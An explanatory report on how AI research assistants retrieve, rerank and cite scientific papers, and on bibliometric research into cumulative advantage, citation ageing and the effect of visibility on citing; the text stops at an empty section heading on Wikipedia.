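# How AI research assistants may change which scientific findings are seen and built on

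## What an AI research assistant does between a question and a reference list

An AI research assistant finds, ranks, summarises or cites scientific papers for a user. It is built on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to prompts. The user types a question in ordinary language, and the tool returns a list of papers or a written answer with references. Some tools, such as Elicit, Consensus, Google Scholar Labs and Ai2 Asta, are meant for researchers. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini do similar work when a user asks them for literature.

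AI research assistants search far more papers than they cite. Elicit reports on its product page, *AI for research & decision-making*, that it searches 138 million papers. In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026) put ten questions to Asta, another assistant. Its reports cited an average of 22 papers in one round of tests and 27 in a repeat a few days later. Which findings a user sees depends on how the assistant narrows the collection to a reference list.

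### What a citation does

A citation is a reference in one scholarly work to another. By citing a paper, authors credit it with a result, a method or an idea, and let readers check the claim and read further. Universities, funders and compilers of league tables also count citations when they judge papers, journals, researchers and institutions.

Researchers cannot test, extend or correct a finding they don't know about, however sound it is, and another team may spend years repeating the work. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI tools across the research process, point out that when a literature review misses a competing method, the omission carries through to the new ideas, the manuscript and even the reply to peer reviewers. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa expect assistants to affect credit too, with people who read an assistant's report becoming more likely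 to cite the papers in it. They offer this as a plausible consequence and did not measure it. If they are right, even a small early difference in visibility could last, because papers with many citations tend to gain new ones faster (cumulative advantage).

### From a question to a pile of candidates

In this invented example, a researcher asks an AI assistant whether a short afternoon nap improves memory in people over 60. The assistant can search 200 million papers. The counts for this question are made up but are of the same order as those of real tools.

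The assistant begins by rewriting the question as search queries. It might search for "daytime napping memory consolidation older adults", then for "siesta cognitive performance", then for trials that compare naps of different lengths. When Google (2025) announced Scholar Labs, it gave the example of a question about caffeine and short-term memory, for which the tool could look up caffeine intake, memory retention and age-specific studies of cognition. The Singapore librarian Aaron Tay, who tested Scholar Labs, estimated that it runs about ten variations of each question, though Google has published little about how it works. The wording of the queries can affect which papers the assistant finds, because papers on siestas and papers on naps may come from research communities that use different terms.

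The queries go to an index, a searchable store of records. No index holds the whole literature. Tay's *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries* (2025) describes the Consensus index as roughly 200 million records, drawn mainly from the open catalogues OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Tay's *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* explains that for most paywalled papers the index contains only the title and abstract. The tool therefore reads far less of the humanities and many social sciences than of computer science or genomics, where authors often publish free copies. A paper outside the index cannot appear in the results, and a paper without full text in the index can match a query only on the content of its title and abstract.

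Retrieval means fetching candidate papers from the index in response to a query. Older databases do this by matching words, and a record either satisfies the query or does not. Most assistants add a search by meaning. A model converts the query and every stored text into embeddings, long lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and the tool returns the texts nearest the query. Tay (2026), in *The Return of the Hit Count in academic AI search?*, points out that every paper in the index lies at some distance from the query, so the search has no natural end and the designers must choose where to cut the list. In one of Tay's searches, the JSTOR library displayed 52 results with a note that they were selected from 10,526. The larger number is probably the size of the pool the system considered. It does not count the relevant papers, so the user cannot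 tell how many good ones fell below the cut.

For the question about naps, a dozen queries return 1,000 hits, which come down to 700 different papers once the tool has removed duplicates.

### From candidates to references

Reranking is the second step of a search, in which a model reorders the candidates that retrieval returned. A retriever encodes the query and the papers separately, which makes it fast enough to compare one query with hundreds of millions of passages, but the comparison is coarse. A reranker processes the query and a passage together and scores the pair. This is more accurate but much slower, so tools apply it only to the candidates.

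Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, published the workings of one such system in unusual detail. OpenScholar searches 45 million open-access papers, which its builders cut into blocks of 250 words. They write the basic procedure that it extends as

y, C = G(x, R(x, D))

where x is the question, D the store of papers, R the retriever, G the language model that writes, y the answer and C the list of citations. The formula makes the dependence plain: the writing model cites from what R returned, and R can return only what D contains.

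AI research assistants often rank papers by more than relevance. OpenScholar adds a normalised citation count to its reranker's scores, and one of its three retrieval routes takes the ten most cited papers for each set of keywords. Consensus reranks its top 1,500 results by fit to the query, citation count, recency and journal reputation. Keenious, another search tool, says its adjustments for citations and recency are modest and reorder publications of similar relevance. A citation bonus could introduce popularity bias, a preference for highly cited work beyond what its relevance justifies, by lifting a famous paper above an obscure one that fits the question better. A bonus for newer work could similarly introduce recency bias by pushing down an older study that answered the question first.

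A ranking bonus for recent or highly cited papers need not be a bias, because citation counts carry some information about quality and a new trial may well supersede an old one. But users rarely request it. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) labelled a sample of the queries that people typed into Asta. About 5% of the queries set a limit on dates, fewer than 1% were for highly cited papers or high-impact journals, and 11% specified a type or quality of publication. So when a tool favours recent or highly cited work, the preference comes mostly from its design.

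Suppose the reranker passes on 50 of the 700 papers about naps. The language model then reads passages from those 50 and writes an answer based on them, citing 24 papers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The choice of which papers to cite is the hardest step to inspect. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa found that the papers Asta retrieved did not match the papers it cited, and that identical questions produced different references four days apart. On a question about the h-index, a measure of researchers' impact, Asta cited more papers (40) than it marked as relevant (30), probably because it can also cite works mentioned inside the passages it quotes.

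Some answers cite from memory, meaning the model names papers it learned about in training without searching an index or reranking results. When Asai and colleagues tested GPT-4o this way in 2024, it invented between 78% and 90% of its citations. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, but users may still not know whether an answer came from a search or from memory. One practitioner quoted in NordMedia Network's *Wiley Releases Comprehensive AI Guidelines after Global Survey Findings* named treating chatbots "like search engines" as the first misconception they had noticed among users.

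### Searching in rounds

A deep research agent is an AI research assistant that searches in several rounds and writes a report with references. Kong and colleagues describe its loop as planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) presents a system in which one model writes a plan and a list of search tasks, others extract passages from the retrieved documents, another merges these passages into short reports, and a last one writes the final text. Reranking can happen in every round. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) places the reranker directly after the search tool, so the agent sees only the documents the reranker selects. What the agent has read shapes its next query, so losing a paper in an early round also means losing any searches it would have prompted.

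Consensus shows its users a flow diagram of this narrowing, and Tay recorded one from its Deep Search mode. The tool ran 20 searches and got 1,004 hits, then found 43 more papers by following citations. It removed 333 that were duplicates or had no abstract, which left 714, and dropped another 141 for low similarity to the question. It selected 50 of the remaining 573. The other 523 had passed the relevance filter, which excluded far fewer papers, and were dropped only because they ranked too low.

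### What the researcher keeps

The researcher who asked about naps opens nine of the 24 cited papers and cites five. There is little direct evidence on how people make this last selection, but the logs of Asta give some idea. Haddad and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, which makes Asta, released 258,935 queries and 432,059 clicks and similar actions from February to August 2025. Between their first and fourth query, users of the report function became 27% more likely to click on the evidence behind a claim. Among users of the function that lists papers, clicks through to the papers fell by 24%, apparently because the generated summaries were enough for them. About half of the people who used the report function came back to an earlier report, typically hours later, so readers may use the same selection of papers more than once.

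Some authors now disclose that they use AI research assistants to find papers. *Lignin-Based Adhesives for Various Packaging Applications*, a review article, lists Consensus and Google Scholar Labs as tools used to identify and screen papers between December 2025 and May 2026. Its authors state that they reviewed and verified all AI-assisted output. Such checking can catch a wrong summary or an irrelevant paper, but it cannot reveal a relevant paper that the tool never displayed.

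### How many researchers use these tools

Surveys show that researchers' use of AI is growing, but their estimates of its level differ, largely because their questions differ. Elsevier's *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work* reports that 58% of researchers in the publisher's 2025 survey had used AI tools for work, up from 37% a year earlier. Research Information's *Researchers' AI expectations undergo "significant reality check"* reports a rise from 57% to 84% over the same period in a survey by another publisher, Wiley. Springer Nature's *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), based on 10,480 responses from March 2026, reports that nearly half of respondents frequently used AI for gathering information and editing. The share was about 48% among researchers with under three years' experience and 34% among those with twenty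 or more.

Fewer people use AI to find papers than use it for research more broadly. *Researchers' Use of AI for Content Discovery and Submission Decisions* (Jarvis and Penny, 2025) surveyed 3,825 people in mid-2025 about how they discover research. Only 23% named AI tools, while 65% named specialist search engines such as Google Scholar, and 4% relied mainly or wholly on AI. The sample came from Springer Nature's websites and reader panel, so it probably over-represents people who already go straight to a publisher.

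A larger and later study by the company Kudos surveyed 11,500 researchers. Research Information's *AI now mediates a third of scholarly information discovery, study finds* reports that one in ten begin a search in an AI tool and a further 25% begin in a general search engine. These two groups seem to make up the "third" in the headline, which would then include every search that starts in a general search engine, where an AI answer may appear. There is some support for this broad definition, since NISO's *Taming the Crocodile Project Releases Phase I Report* (2026) notes that people can receive AI results without having chosen an AI tool, and 40% of the researchers surveyed did not know that no human reviews such results.

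Elicit claims over 5 million researchers as users. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports that about 1.3 million people a week discuss advanced science and mathematics with ChatGPT, and lists literature review among their common tasks. Neither figure measures how often a search ended in a citation. Springer Nature found that general-purpose models account for 75.9% of all the tools its respondents mentioned, so most use is of tools whose ranking rules are less well documented than those of specialised assistants.

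### Wider or narrower, and compared with what

AI research assistants could plausibly widen the range of work that scientists see. Search by meaning can find a relevant paper that shares no keywords with the question, and an assistant will try more phrasings than most people have patience for. OpenAI says its models can surface "unexpected or obscure references" in mathematics. In *How to make your academic work visible to AI*, Vigneswaran (2026) argues instead that visibility to AI is building on citation metrics, so highly cited work will become even easier to find. OpenAI is describing its own product and Vigneswaran is writing an opinion piece, so resolving the disagreement will require measurements.

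Whether an AI research assistant narrows what researchers read depends on what it is compared with. Suppose an assistant answers a question about naps by citing 24 papers from 700 candidates, and 18 of the 24 are among the most cited in their field. Compared with a random draw from the candidates, that would look like a severe narrowing. But the same researcher, using Google Scholar and a colleague's recommendations, might have found 24 papers of which 22 were among the most cited, in which case the assistant broadened the selection. If a thousand researchers ask about naps and all receive mostly the same 24 papers, they may collectively read fewer different papers than before, even if each of them reads more widely.

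## How citations accumulate and age

Long before AI research assistants existed, researchers gave most of their citations to a minority of papers. Specialists in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, attribute this pattern largely to two opposing processes. Papers with many citations attract new ones faster, but almost all papers lose attention as they age.

### The Matthew effect

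In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert K. Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States. The laureates repeatedly complained that when a famous and an unknown scientist wrote a paper together, or made the same discovery independently, the famous one got most of the credit. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will be given more, and those who have not will lose even what they have.

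The effect also changes which findings scientists notice. Merton proposed that a result becomes more visible when an eminent scientist presents it, because readers have too much to read and look for shortcuts. A chemist at the time read about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals. In a study by the American Psychological Association, author identity guided between 15% and 23% of psychologists' reading choices. An author's name is an authority cue, which is information about a paper's standing rather than its content.

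Merton thought this partly useful, since reputation directs limited attention to people whose earlier work was good. But it also puts good work by unknown authors at a disadvantage. The Royal Society rejected John Waterston's paper on the speed of molecules as nonsense, though the paper later became a classic. A committee turned down a manuscript by the physicist Lord Rayleigh when his name was missing from it, then saw its merits after learning that he had written it. These are anecdotes, and Merton admitted that almost nothing was known about how often editors and referees behaved this way.

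### Price's model of cumulative advantage

In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price turned Merton's idea about scientists into a probability model that applies to papers. In the model, the probability that a new citation goes to a paper is proportional to one plus the number of citations the paper already has. The added one treats publication as a first citation, and without it a new paper could never be cited.

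Three papers, A, B and C, start with no citations. Each has a weight of 1 and a one-in-three chance of the first citation. If A gets it by luck, the weights become 2, 1 and 1, and A's chance of the next citation rises to one half. If A is cited again, its chance rises to three fifths, and after a third citation to two thirds. A then has three citations and the others have none, although nothing distinguished the papers at the start.

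To show what this does to a large population, Price used urns of coloured balls. Each urn begins with one red and one black ball. Drawing red counts as a success and adds another red ball, while drawing black ends the draws from that urn. The chance of success is 1/2 on the first draw, 2/3 on the second and 3/4 on the third. Out of 1,000 urns, about 500 will have no successes, 333 will have at least two, 100 at least nine, ten at least 99, and one at least 999. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve.

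In Price's full model new papers keep arriving. For large n, the number of papers with n citations is then proportional to

1 / n^α, where α = 2 + 1/M

and M is the average number of citations per paper in the period counted. In a citation index covering one year M is close to 1, so the exponent α should be near 3, and papers with ten times as many citations should be about a thousand times rarer. Over a longer period M grows and the exponent falls towards 2. Price measured 3.2 for a one-year index and 2.1 for a five-year index, which is close to the prediction. The top of the real distribution was even more extreme. A 1951 paper by Lowry and colleagues collected 29,655 citations between 1961 and 1972, almost five times as many as the runner-up.

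Later researchers disputed the exact shape of the distribution. Traag (2022) reviews this literature in *Citation models and research evaluation* and concludes that citation counts are approximately lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Mixing papers from different years or fields makes the tail heavier and more like Price's. The inequality is large under either description.

Cumulative advantage can arise even when nobody looks at citation counts. In several models in Traag's review, an author finds one paper more or less at random and then follows a reference in it. A paper with 50 citations appears in 50 reference lists, so authors who search this way reach it 50 times as often as they reach a paper with one. Some AI research assistants search the same way. The Deep Search mode of Consensus, for example, also adds papers by following citations.

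Citation inequality can fall despite cumulative advantage. *The Memory of Science* (Pan, Petersen and colleagues, 2016) analysed 32.6 million publications from 1965 to 2012. Inequality, which AI research assistants might increase, fell slowly over that period, mainly because far fewer papers went uncited. About 30% of science papers from 1980 still had no citations after five years, compared with about 10% of those from 2005. Authors were publishing more papers with longer reference lists, so the total number of references grew faster than the number of papers.

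### Ageing, half-life and the Price index

Under Price's rule alone, the oldest papers would on average stay the most cited for ever. In practice, a paper's citation rate rises for a few years and then declines, a pattern known as citation ageing. This can happen even when the paper is correct. Traag lists several causes: newer results may replace it, its field may lose interest in the question, or its contribution may become so familiar that authors stop citing it, as with the Nash equilibrium in game theory.

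To measure ageing, researchers can look backward from the papers published in one year and record reference age, which is how many years older a cited work is than the paper citing it. They can also follow one paper forward in time and count the citations it receives each year.

The term half-life has two meanings. For a body of literature, it is the median age of its references. For a single paper, it is the time after which yearly citations never again reach half of their peak. The Price index is the share of references to work less than a fixed number of years old, usually five. Suppose a paper cites ten works aged 1, 2, 2, 3, 6, 8, 9, 12, 20 and 45 years. The median reference age is seven years and the Price index is 40%. The mean age is higher, at 10.8 years, because of the 45-year-old work.

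All of these measures depend on how fast science grows. If the number of papers rises every year, authors will cite more recent work because there is more of it. Traag cites the librarian Maurice Line, who calculated that when the literature grows by 5% a year, a median age of seven years corresponds to a half-life of almost 14 years after correcting for growth.

### A model with fitness, citations and age

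Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, combined cumulative advantage and ageing in a model of single papers. The chance that paper i attracts a citation at time t after publication is

Π_i(t) ∝ η_i × c_i(t) × P_i(t)

Here c_i(t) is the number of citations the paper already has, as in Price's model. The fitness η_i stands for how strongly the research community responds to the paper. P_i(t) is the ageing term, a lognormal curve that climbs quickly and falls slowly:

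P_i(t) = exp[−(ln t − μ_i)² / (2σ_i²)] / (√(2π) σ_i t)

The parameter μ_i sets how soon the paper collects the bulk of its citations, and σ_i sets how long its appeal lasts. Since the three terms multiply, a famous paper can lose out to a new one if it has aged enough. Solving the model gives the total number of citations at time t:

c_i(t) = m × (exp[λ_i Φ((ln t − μ_i)/σ_i)] − 1)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as the paper ages. λ_i is the paper's fitness relative to others, after adjusting for the growth of the literature. The constant m is the average number of references in a new paper, which Wang and colleagues set at 30. Like Price's "plus one", it also allows a paper with no citations to start gaining them.

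One physics paper had fitted values of λ = 2.87, μ = 7.38 and σ = 1.2, with time apparently in days. Its characteristic time is then e^7.38, or about 1,600 days (4.4 years). With these values, the formula gives the following history.

| Time since publication | Φ | Total citations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.11 | 11 |
| 4.4 years | 0.50 | 96 |
| 10 years | 0.75 | 231 |
| 30 years | 0.95 | 422 |
| Eventually | 1.00 | 499 |

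The lifetime total in the last row is m(e^λ − 1), so it depends only on fitness. A paper with λ = 1 ends with 51.5 citations. The example paper has less than three times that fitness but ends with almost ten times the citations. If citations did not attract further citations, the formula would reduce to mλ, and the two papers would end with 30 and 86. Cumulative advantage turns a moderate difference in how readers respond into a much larger difference in citations.

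The model also gives reason not to judge papers by their early citation counts. Wang and colleagues picked papers with λ close to 1 from three journals of very different prestige, *Cell*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review B*. The *Cell* papers were ahead in the first few years, but by year 20 the totals had converged. Among papers they picked for having equal citations at year two, the totals grew further apart over time.

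Researchers disagree about how well the model predicts citations. When Wang and colleagues fitted it to the first five years of physics papers from the 1960s, 93.5% of the papers were still inside the predicted range 25 years later. Predicting a range is easier than predicting a single number. Traag recounts that a different team, Wang, Mei and Hicks, got more accurate results from a naive forecast, and that the model's creators blamed overfitting, which they said better statistical methods would prevent. The naive forecast assumed that papers would gain no citations after year five, so it is of little use for predicting future citations. Predicting totals is also a weak test, because each total includes citations from earlier years. Even if yearly citations were completely random, totals at year ten and year 15 would have a correlation of about 0.82. Forecasts of new citations alone would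 be more informative. A later retest, *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (2021), found that the model did remarkably well for two classes of papers.

### Papers fade faster while references grow older

*Attention decay in science* (Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues, 2015) measured how citations change as papers age, using papers in medicine, molecular biology, chemistry and physics published up to 2010. Yearly citations typically peaked two to seven years after publication. For most papers, they then declined along an exponential curve that levelled off above zero. Over the decades, the decline became faster and the average half-life of a paper shortened.

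They then measured time in papers instead of years, counting how many articles the discipline published between a paper's peak and its half-life. On this scale, half-lives were roughly constant. A paper from 2000 reached its half-life after about as many new publications as one from 1970, but those publications appeared in less time. This result depends on defining half-life by the last drop below half of the peak. If it is defined by the first drop, half-life grows over time on the same scale.

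*On the Shoulders of Giants* (Verstak, Acharya and colleagues, 2014), a study by Google staff, appears to show the opposite. It found that articles at least ten years old received 36% of citations in 2013, up from about 28% in 1990. The share in 2013 ranged from 28% in computer science to 51% in the humanities. It had risen since 1990 in seven of nine broad areas and hardly changed in chemistry and engineering. *Reviving the past* (Martín-Martín, Orduña-Malea and colleagues, 2015) confirmed the overall trend with a different data source.

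Both findings can be true because one is measured per paper and the other across all references. Growth alone can reduce the citations each paper receives over time while raising the share that goes to older work as a whole. A new field might publish 100 papers in its first decade, 200 in its second, 400 in its third and 800 in its fourth, with each paper after the first decade citing ten works at random from earlier decades. A first-decade paper would receive on average 20 citations in the second decade, 13 in the third and 11 in the fourth. Over the same period, the share of references to work from before the previous decade would rise from zero to 33% and then 43%, because the earlier literature would span more decades. Researchers' citing habits would not have changed. Traag describes a similar model by Leo Egghe, in which growth and random citing are enough to raise the average reference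 age and lower the Price index.

A few lasting classics could also explain how references can get older while the typical paper fades faster. Suppose ten papers each used to fall from a peak of ten citations a year to four at age ten. Later, nine such papers fall from ten to two, while a tenth stays at 40. The typical paper now fades faster, but at age ten the group as a whole receives about 45 citations for every 100 at its peak, up from 40. This example does not explain why the typical paper fades faster, and neither study tested whether classics actually have this effect.

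Pan and colleagues looked at the whole range of reference ages. Works between about six and 50 years old increased their share of references by an average of 25%, while the newest and the very oldest works lost share. If users of AI research assistants cite newer work, they will reverse a trend that lasted for decades.

The cause of that trend is less certain. Verstak and colleagues credit digitised archives and search engines that rank by relevance instead of date, because the trend sped up after 2001, when both were spreading. The timing is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it. In *Back to the past*, Martín-Martín, Orduna-Malea and Ayllón (2016) offer a more critical explanation, that Google Scholar itself pushed citations towards older work because it favours highly cited papers and people seldom look past the first page of results.

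### Sleeping beauties

Some papers attract almost no attention for decades and then become famous. Bibliometricians call them sleeping beauties. Earlier studies identified them with fixed cut-offs, such as a minimum number of quiet years, so the answer to how common they are depended on the cut-offs. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced these with a "beauty coefficient" that anyone can calculate for any paper:

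B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t), summed from t = 0 to t = t_m

Here c_t is the number of citations in year t after publication, and t_m is the year its citations peak. ℓ_t is the height in year t of a straight line from the first year's count to the peak. The coefficient adds up how far the paper stays below that line, and dividing by c_t lowers the score for early citations. A paper with yearly citations of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8 has a line of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so B = 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. A paper that climbs steadily through 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 scores zero, and so does one that peaks in the year it appears.

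Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22 million papers. The highest score, 11,600, went to Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption, the way substances in a solution stick to surfaces. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2002, as did those of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper introducing principal component analysis, now a standard statistical method. Citations of the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete did not rise sharply until 1994, even though Einstein was already famous when it was published.

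Ke and colleagues found that papers' scores for delayed recognition form a continuous range, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) uses cut-offs, and estimates that about one in a thousand papers with few or no citations in their first five years will become a sleeping beauty. The results are compatible, since any cut-off in a continuous range will make the papers beyond it look like a rare and separate group.

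Cumulative advantage alone does not produce such histories. When Ke and colleagues reassigned the references in a large set of physics papers according to Price's rule, the range of scores was much narrower than in the real data. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their model cannot account for late revivals. The attention that revives a paper often comes from outside its field. About 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. The anthropologist Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of conflict in a small group went largely unnoticed for about 30 years, until network scientists adopted its data as a standard test for their methods.

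A ranking that rewards citations would place papers low in the results for as long as they go largely uncited. William Hummers and Richard Offeman described a way to make graphite oxide in 1958, but their paper did not begin to attract many citations until 2007. For most of that time, a citation bonus would have placed it below more cited papers that matched a query equally well. Search by meaning might help readers from other disciplines find such a paper, but only if the ranking does not then lower it for having few citations.

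### Quality and luck

A paper with many citations usually goes on to receive more, but this does not prove that the early citations caused the later ones. Traag points out that the same pattern would appear if every paper gained citations at its own constant rate, regardless of how many it already had. Suppose one paper receives two citations a year and another receives ten. After five years they have 10 and 50, and in the next five years they gain another 10 and 50. A plot of new citations against old ones would show a rich-get-richer pattern, even though no citation in the example led to another.

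Citation counts are a reasonable guide for a search tool if citation rates differ because some papers are better. But if some papers were luckier at the start or had better-known authors, a tool that ranks by citations extends that advantage. Price thought that the size of the first pulse of citations, soon after publication, must measure quality. Merton's evidence suggests that it also depends on the author's fame.

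Wang and colleagues define fitness (λ) as the community's collective response to a paper, to avoid judging its intrinsic value. Fitness therefore does not separate that value from the effect of an author's reputation. Suppose that a paper would have had λ = 1 under an unknown name and that a famous co-author raises this to 1.2. Its lifetime total would rise from about 52 citations to 70. A better experiment might have raised λ by the same amount, and the fitted curve would be identical.

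More citation data of the same kind will not solve this because, as Traag argues, the quality of research cannot be observed directly. Peer review is an imperfect substitute, since reviewers often disagree about the same paper. Experiments can answer the narrower question of whether visibility affects citations. If researchers change a paper's visibility but not its content, any difference in citations must come from visibility.

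## What earlier changes in search and visibility did to citing

Before AI research assistants appeared, journals moved online, email alerts announced new work, and Wikipedia became a common place to look up scientific topics. These changes in how researchers found papers offer evidence on whether visibility affects citing. The evidence on online journals covers the most papers but is the most disputed, because nobody chose at random which journals went online.

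### Journals go online

Evans (2008), in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, reported that online archives narrowed what researchers cite, even though they make more papers available. Evans combined citation records from 1945 to 2005 with a directory that listed, from 1998, which journals were online and how far back their archives went. Journals that had come online by 2006 accounted for 26 million articles. Evans compared each journal or subfield only with itself over time, so lasting differences between fields could not explain the results. The models also adjusted for the year, the length of the citing articles and their number of references.

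The average age of references fell by 0.088 years for each additional year of back issues online. References in the sample were 5.6 years old on average, and 15 more years of archives would bring this below 4.5. Researchers also cited fewer different articles. One more year of free access was associated with a 14% drop in the number of different articles cited, and the model predicts that five more years of both free and paid access would reduce that number from 600 to 200 for a typical journal.

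Evans measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, which squares each article's share of the citations and sums the squares. If four articles each have a quarter of the citations, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, it is 0.52. Ten more years of paid archives raised the predicted index within a journal from 0.088 to 0.105, roughly equivalent to going from eleven equally cited articles to nine or ten. Free archives slightly lowered concentration within journals but raised it within subfields.

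Evans blamed the way people search. Readers leafing through a print journal pass many loosely related articles, including old ones. Online, they go straight to relevant articles and follow links to work that others already cite. Evans expected this to make researchers agree faster, and warned that they would soon forget ideas that did not catch on quickly.

The data cannot confirm this explanation. Comparing a journal with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences between journals, but a journal may have gone online when its field was changing for other reasons. The Scholarly Kitchen (2008), a blog about academic publishing, called a causal link between archive access and narrower citing "spurious". Narrower citing also would not prove narrower reading. Open Access News (2008) suggested that researchers might be viewing more articles but citing fewer, perhaps because wider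 reading helped them pick out the useful ones.

Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, challenged the finding itself. They counted citations to 27 million papers in the Web of Science, a large citation database, within two and five years of publication. In medicine, 80% of citations went to the most-cited 24% of papers from 1990 and the most-cited 33% from 2005. Over the same period, that share of papers rose from 23% to 28% in the natural sciences and engineering, and from 19% to 28% in the social sciences. Citations were spreading over a larger share of papers in all three areas while journals were going online, and only the humanities showed no trend.

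Larivière and colleagues concluded that the effect Evans reported was either marginal or an artefact. That goes further than their data allow because, as they acknowledge, they did not measure which journals were online. They described how citations changed overall, whereas Evans estimated how much online access had changed them. Evans also found that the number of different articles researchers cited rose every year from 1965 to 2005, and argued that it would have risen faster without online archives. Suppose researchers in a field cite 1,000 different articles one year and 1,300 a decade later, but would have cited 1,500 if the archives had stayed in print. The number has risen by 300, but it is 200 lower than it would have been without online access. The same reasoning could reconcile Evans's finding that online access made references newer with the long rise in their average age.

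The size of Evans's estimates is harder to accept. If five more years of access cut the number of articles cited in a journal by two thirds, that number would have had to triple for other reasons just to stay level. The overall figures don't show signs of such a large loss.

Trends in concentration also depend on the measure used. The Herfindahl index ignores uncited papers, and it falls as the literature grows, because 200 equally cited papers score half as much as 100. Larivière and colleagues found a long decline in this index but attributed it simply to growth. Their figures for the top papers do count uncited papers, so they show less concentration whenever fewer papers go uncited. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, found, as Pan and colleagues had, that concentration fell mainly because fewer papers went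 uncited. Fewer papers can go uncited while the most cited ones keep their lead over the rest.

Citing as a whole did not narrow when journals went online, but online search may have slowed its broadening. Cases where some papers were more visible by chance can help show whether visibility changes citing.

### First place in a list

One such case comes from arXiv, a website where physicists and others post papers, often before a journal publishes them. Each weekday, subscribers receive a list of the new papers in their field, with abstracts, in order of submission. Only the first two entries fit on a typical screen. The order lasts one day, and the site's search results and monthly listings don't preserve it.

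Papers at the top of these lists later had more citations, but many of their authors had timed their submissions to get there. The daily deadline was 16:00 US Eastern time, and papers that arrived just after it headed the next day's list. Astrophysicists submitted at least five times as many papers in the ten minutes after the deadline as in any ten-minute period outside the first half hour. If authors time their submissions this way mainly for their best work, papers at the top will have more citations even if readers ignore position.

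Haque and Ginsparg (2009) used submission times to separate the two explanations. They took papers from 2002 to 2004 and collected their citations in 2008. In astrophysics, they assumed that authors who submitted within ten minutes of the deadline wanted a high position and that those who submitted more than half an hour after it did not care, and they left out the papers in between. Some of the later papers still appeared near the top, because few authors had rushed to submit that day or an administrator had removed a paper above them.

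The authors' choices mattered a great deal. Papers from the first ten minutes had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for later ones. Position also mattered, as later papers that landed in the top three places by accident had a median of 12 citations, compared with 9 for papers in places 10 to 40. The table shows how much higher the median was for first place than for lower places.

| Field | Citations, all papers in first place | Citations, accidental first place | Early downloads, all papers in first place | Early downloads, accidental first place |
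|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | +83% | +44% | +82% | +53% |
| Particle physics, theory | +50% | +38% | +61% | +44% |
| Particle physics, phenomenology | +100% | +71% | +58% | +46% |

Haque and Ginsparg suggest that the extra readers produce a few early citations, which then attract others. If they are right, an accident of timing can give a paper a cumulative advantage.

Papers that came first by accident were not placed quite at random, however. Haque and Ginsparg counted every paper submitted more than 20 minutes after the deadline in the two particle physics fields as accidental, but some of those authors may still have been hoping for a high position. *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010) found that papers near the end of the list in the same two fields also gained readers and citations, almost as many as those near the top.

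A weekly email from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, gives a cleaner test. It announces about 20 new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. Until 2015, staff listed the papers in the order they finished routine checks, an order authors could not predict. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) found that papers in first place were no more likely than others to have a highly cited author. No one had ever asked the employee who compiled the list for a better position.

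Feenberg and colleagues compared papers announced in the same week, adjusting for the day of submission and the length of any delay. Being listed first brought 33% more views, about 30% more downloads and 27% more citations. Papers in the sample averaged about 14 citations, so the increase is roughly four citations. The citation estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 52%. Being listed second brought no clear gain. The last paper on the list had more views and downloads than its neighbours but no clear increase in citations.

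The researchers think busy readers skim, looking mainly at the most prominent places. The advantage of being listed first appeared to be larger in long lists. Subscribers with university addresses favoured the first paper nearly as much as everyone else, so expertise did not protect readers from this bias. After seeing the results, the NBER began to randomise the order of papers in each individual email, so the first paper is no longer the same for everyone, though readers may still favour it.

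A 1978 newspaper strike created a similar experiment outside academic lists. Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, describe a 1991 study by Phillips and colleagues of medical papers covered in the *New York Times*. Covered papers received 73% more citations in the first year. During the strike, journalists kept choosing and writing about papers, but their articles never reached readers. The papers they chose in those weeks had no comparable advantage, which suggests that the publicity caused the extra citations, not just the journalists' choice of better papers.

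More readers do not always mean more citations. Haque and Ginsparg describe a trial in which Davis and colleagues made randomly chosen articles in 11 journals free to read. People downloaded the free articles more often but did not cite them more over the following year. Perhaps most researchers who might have cited them already had library access, so the new readers were largely people who do not write papers. One year is also a short time for citations to appear.

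### Adding papers to Wikipedia

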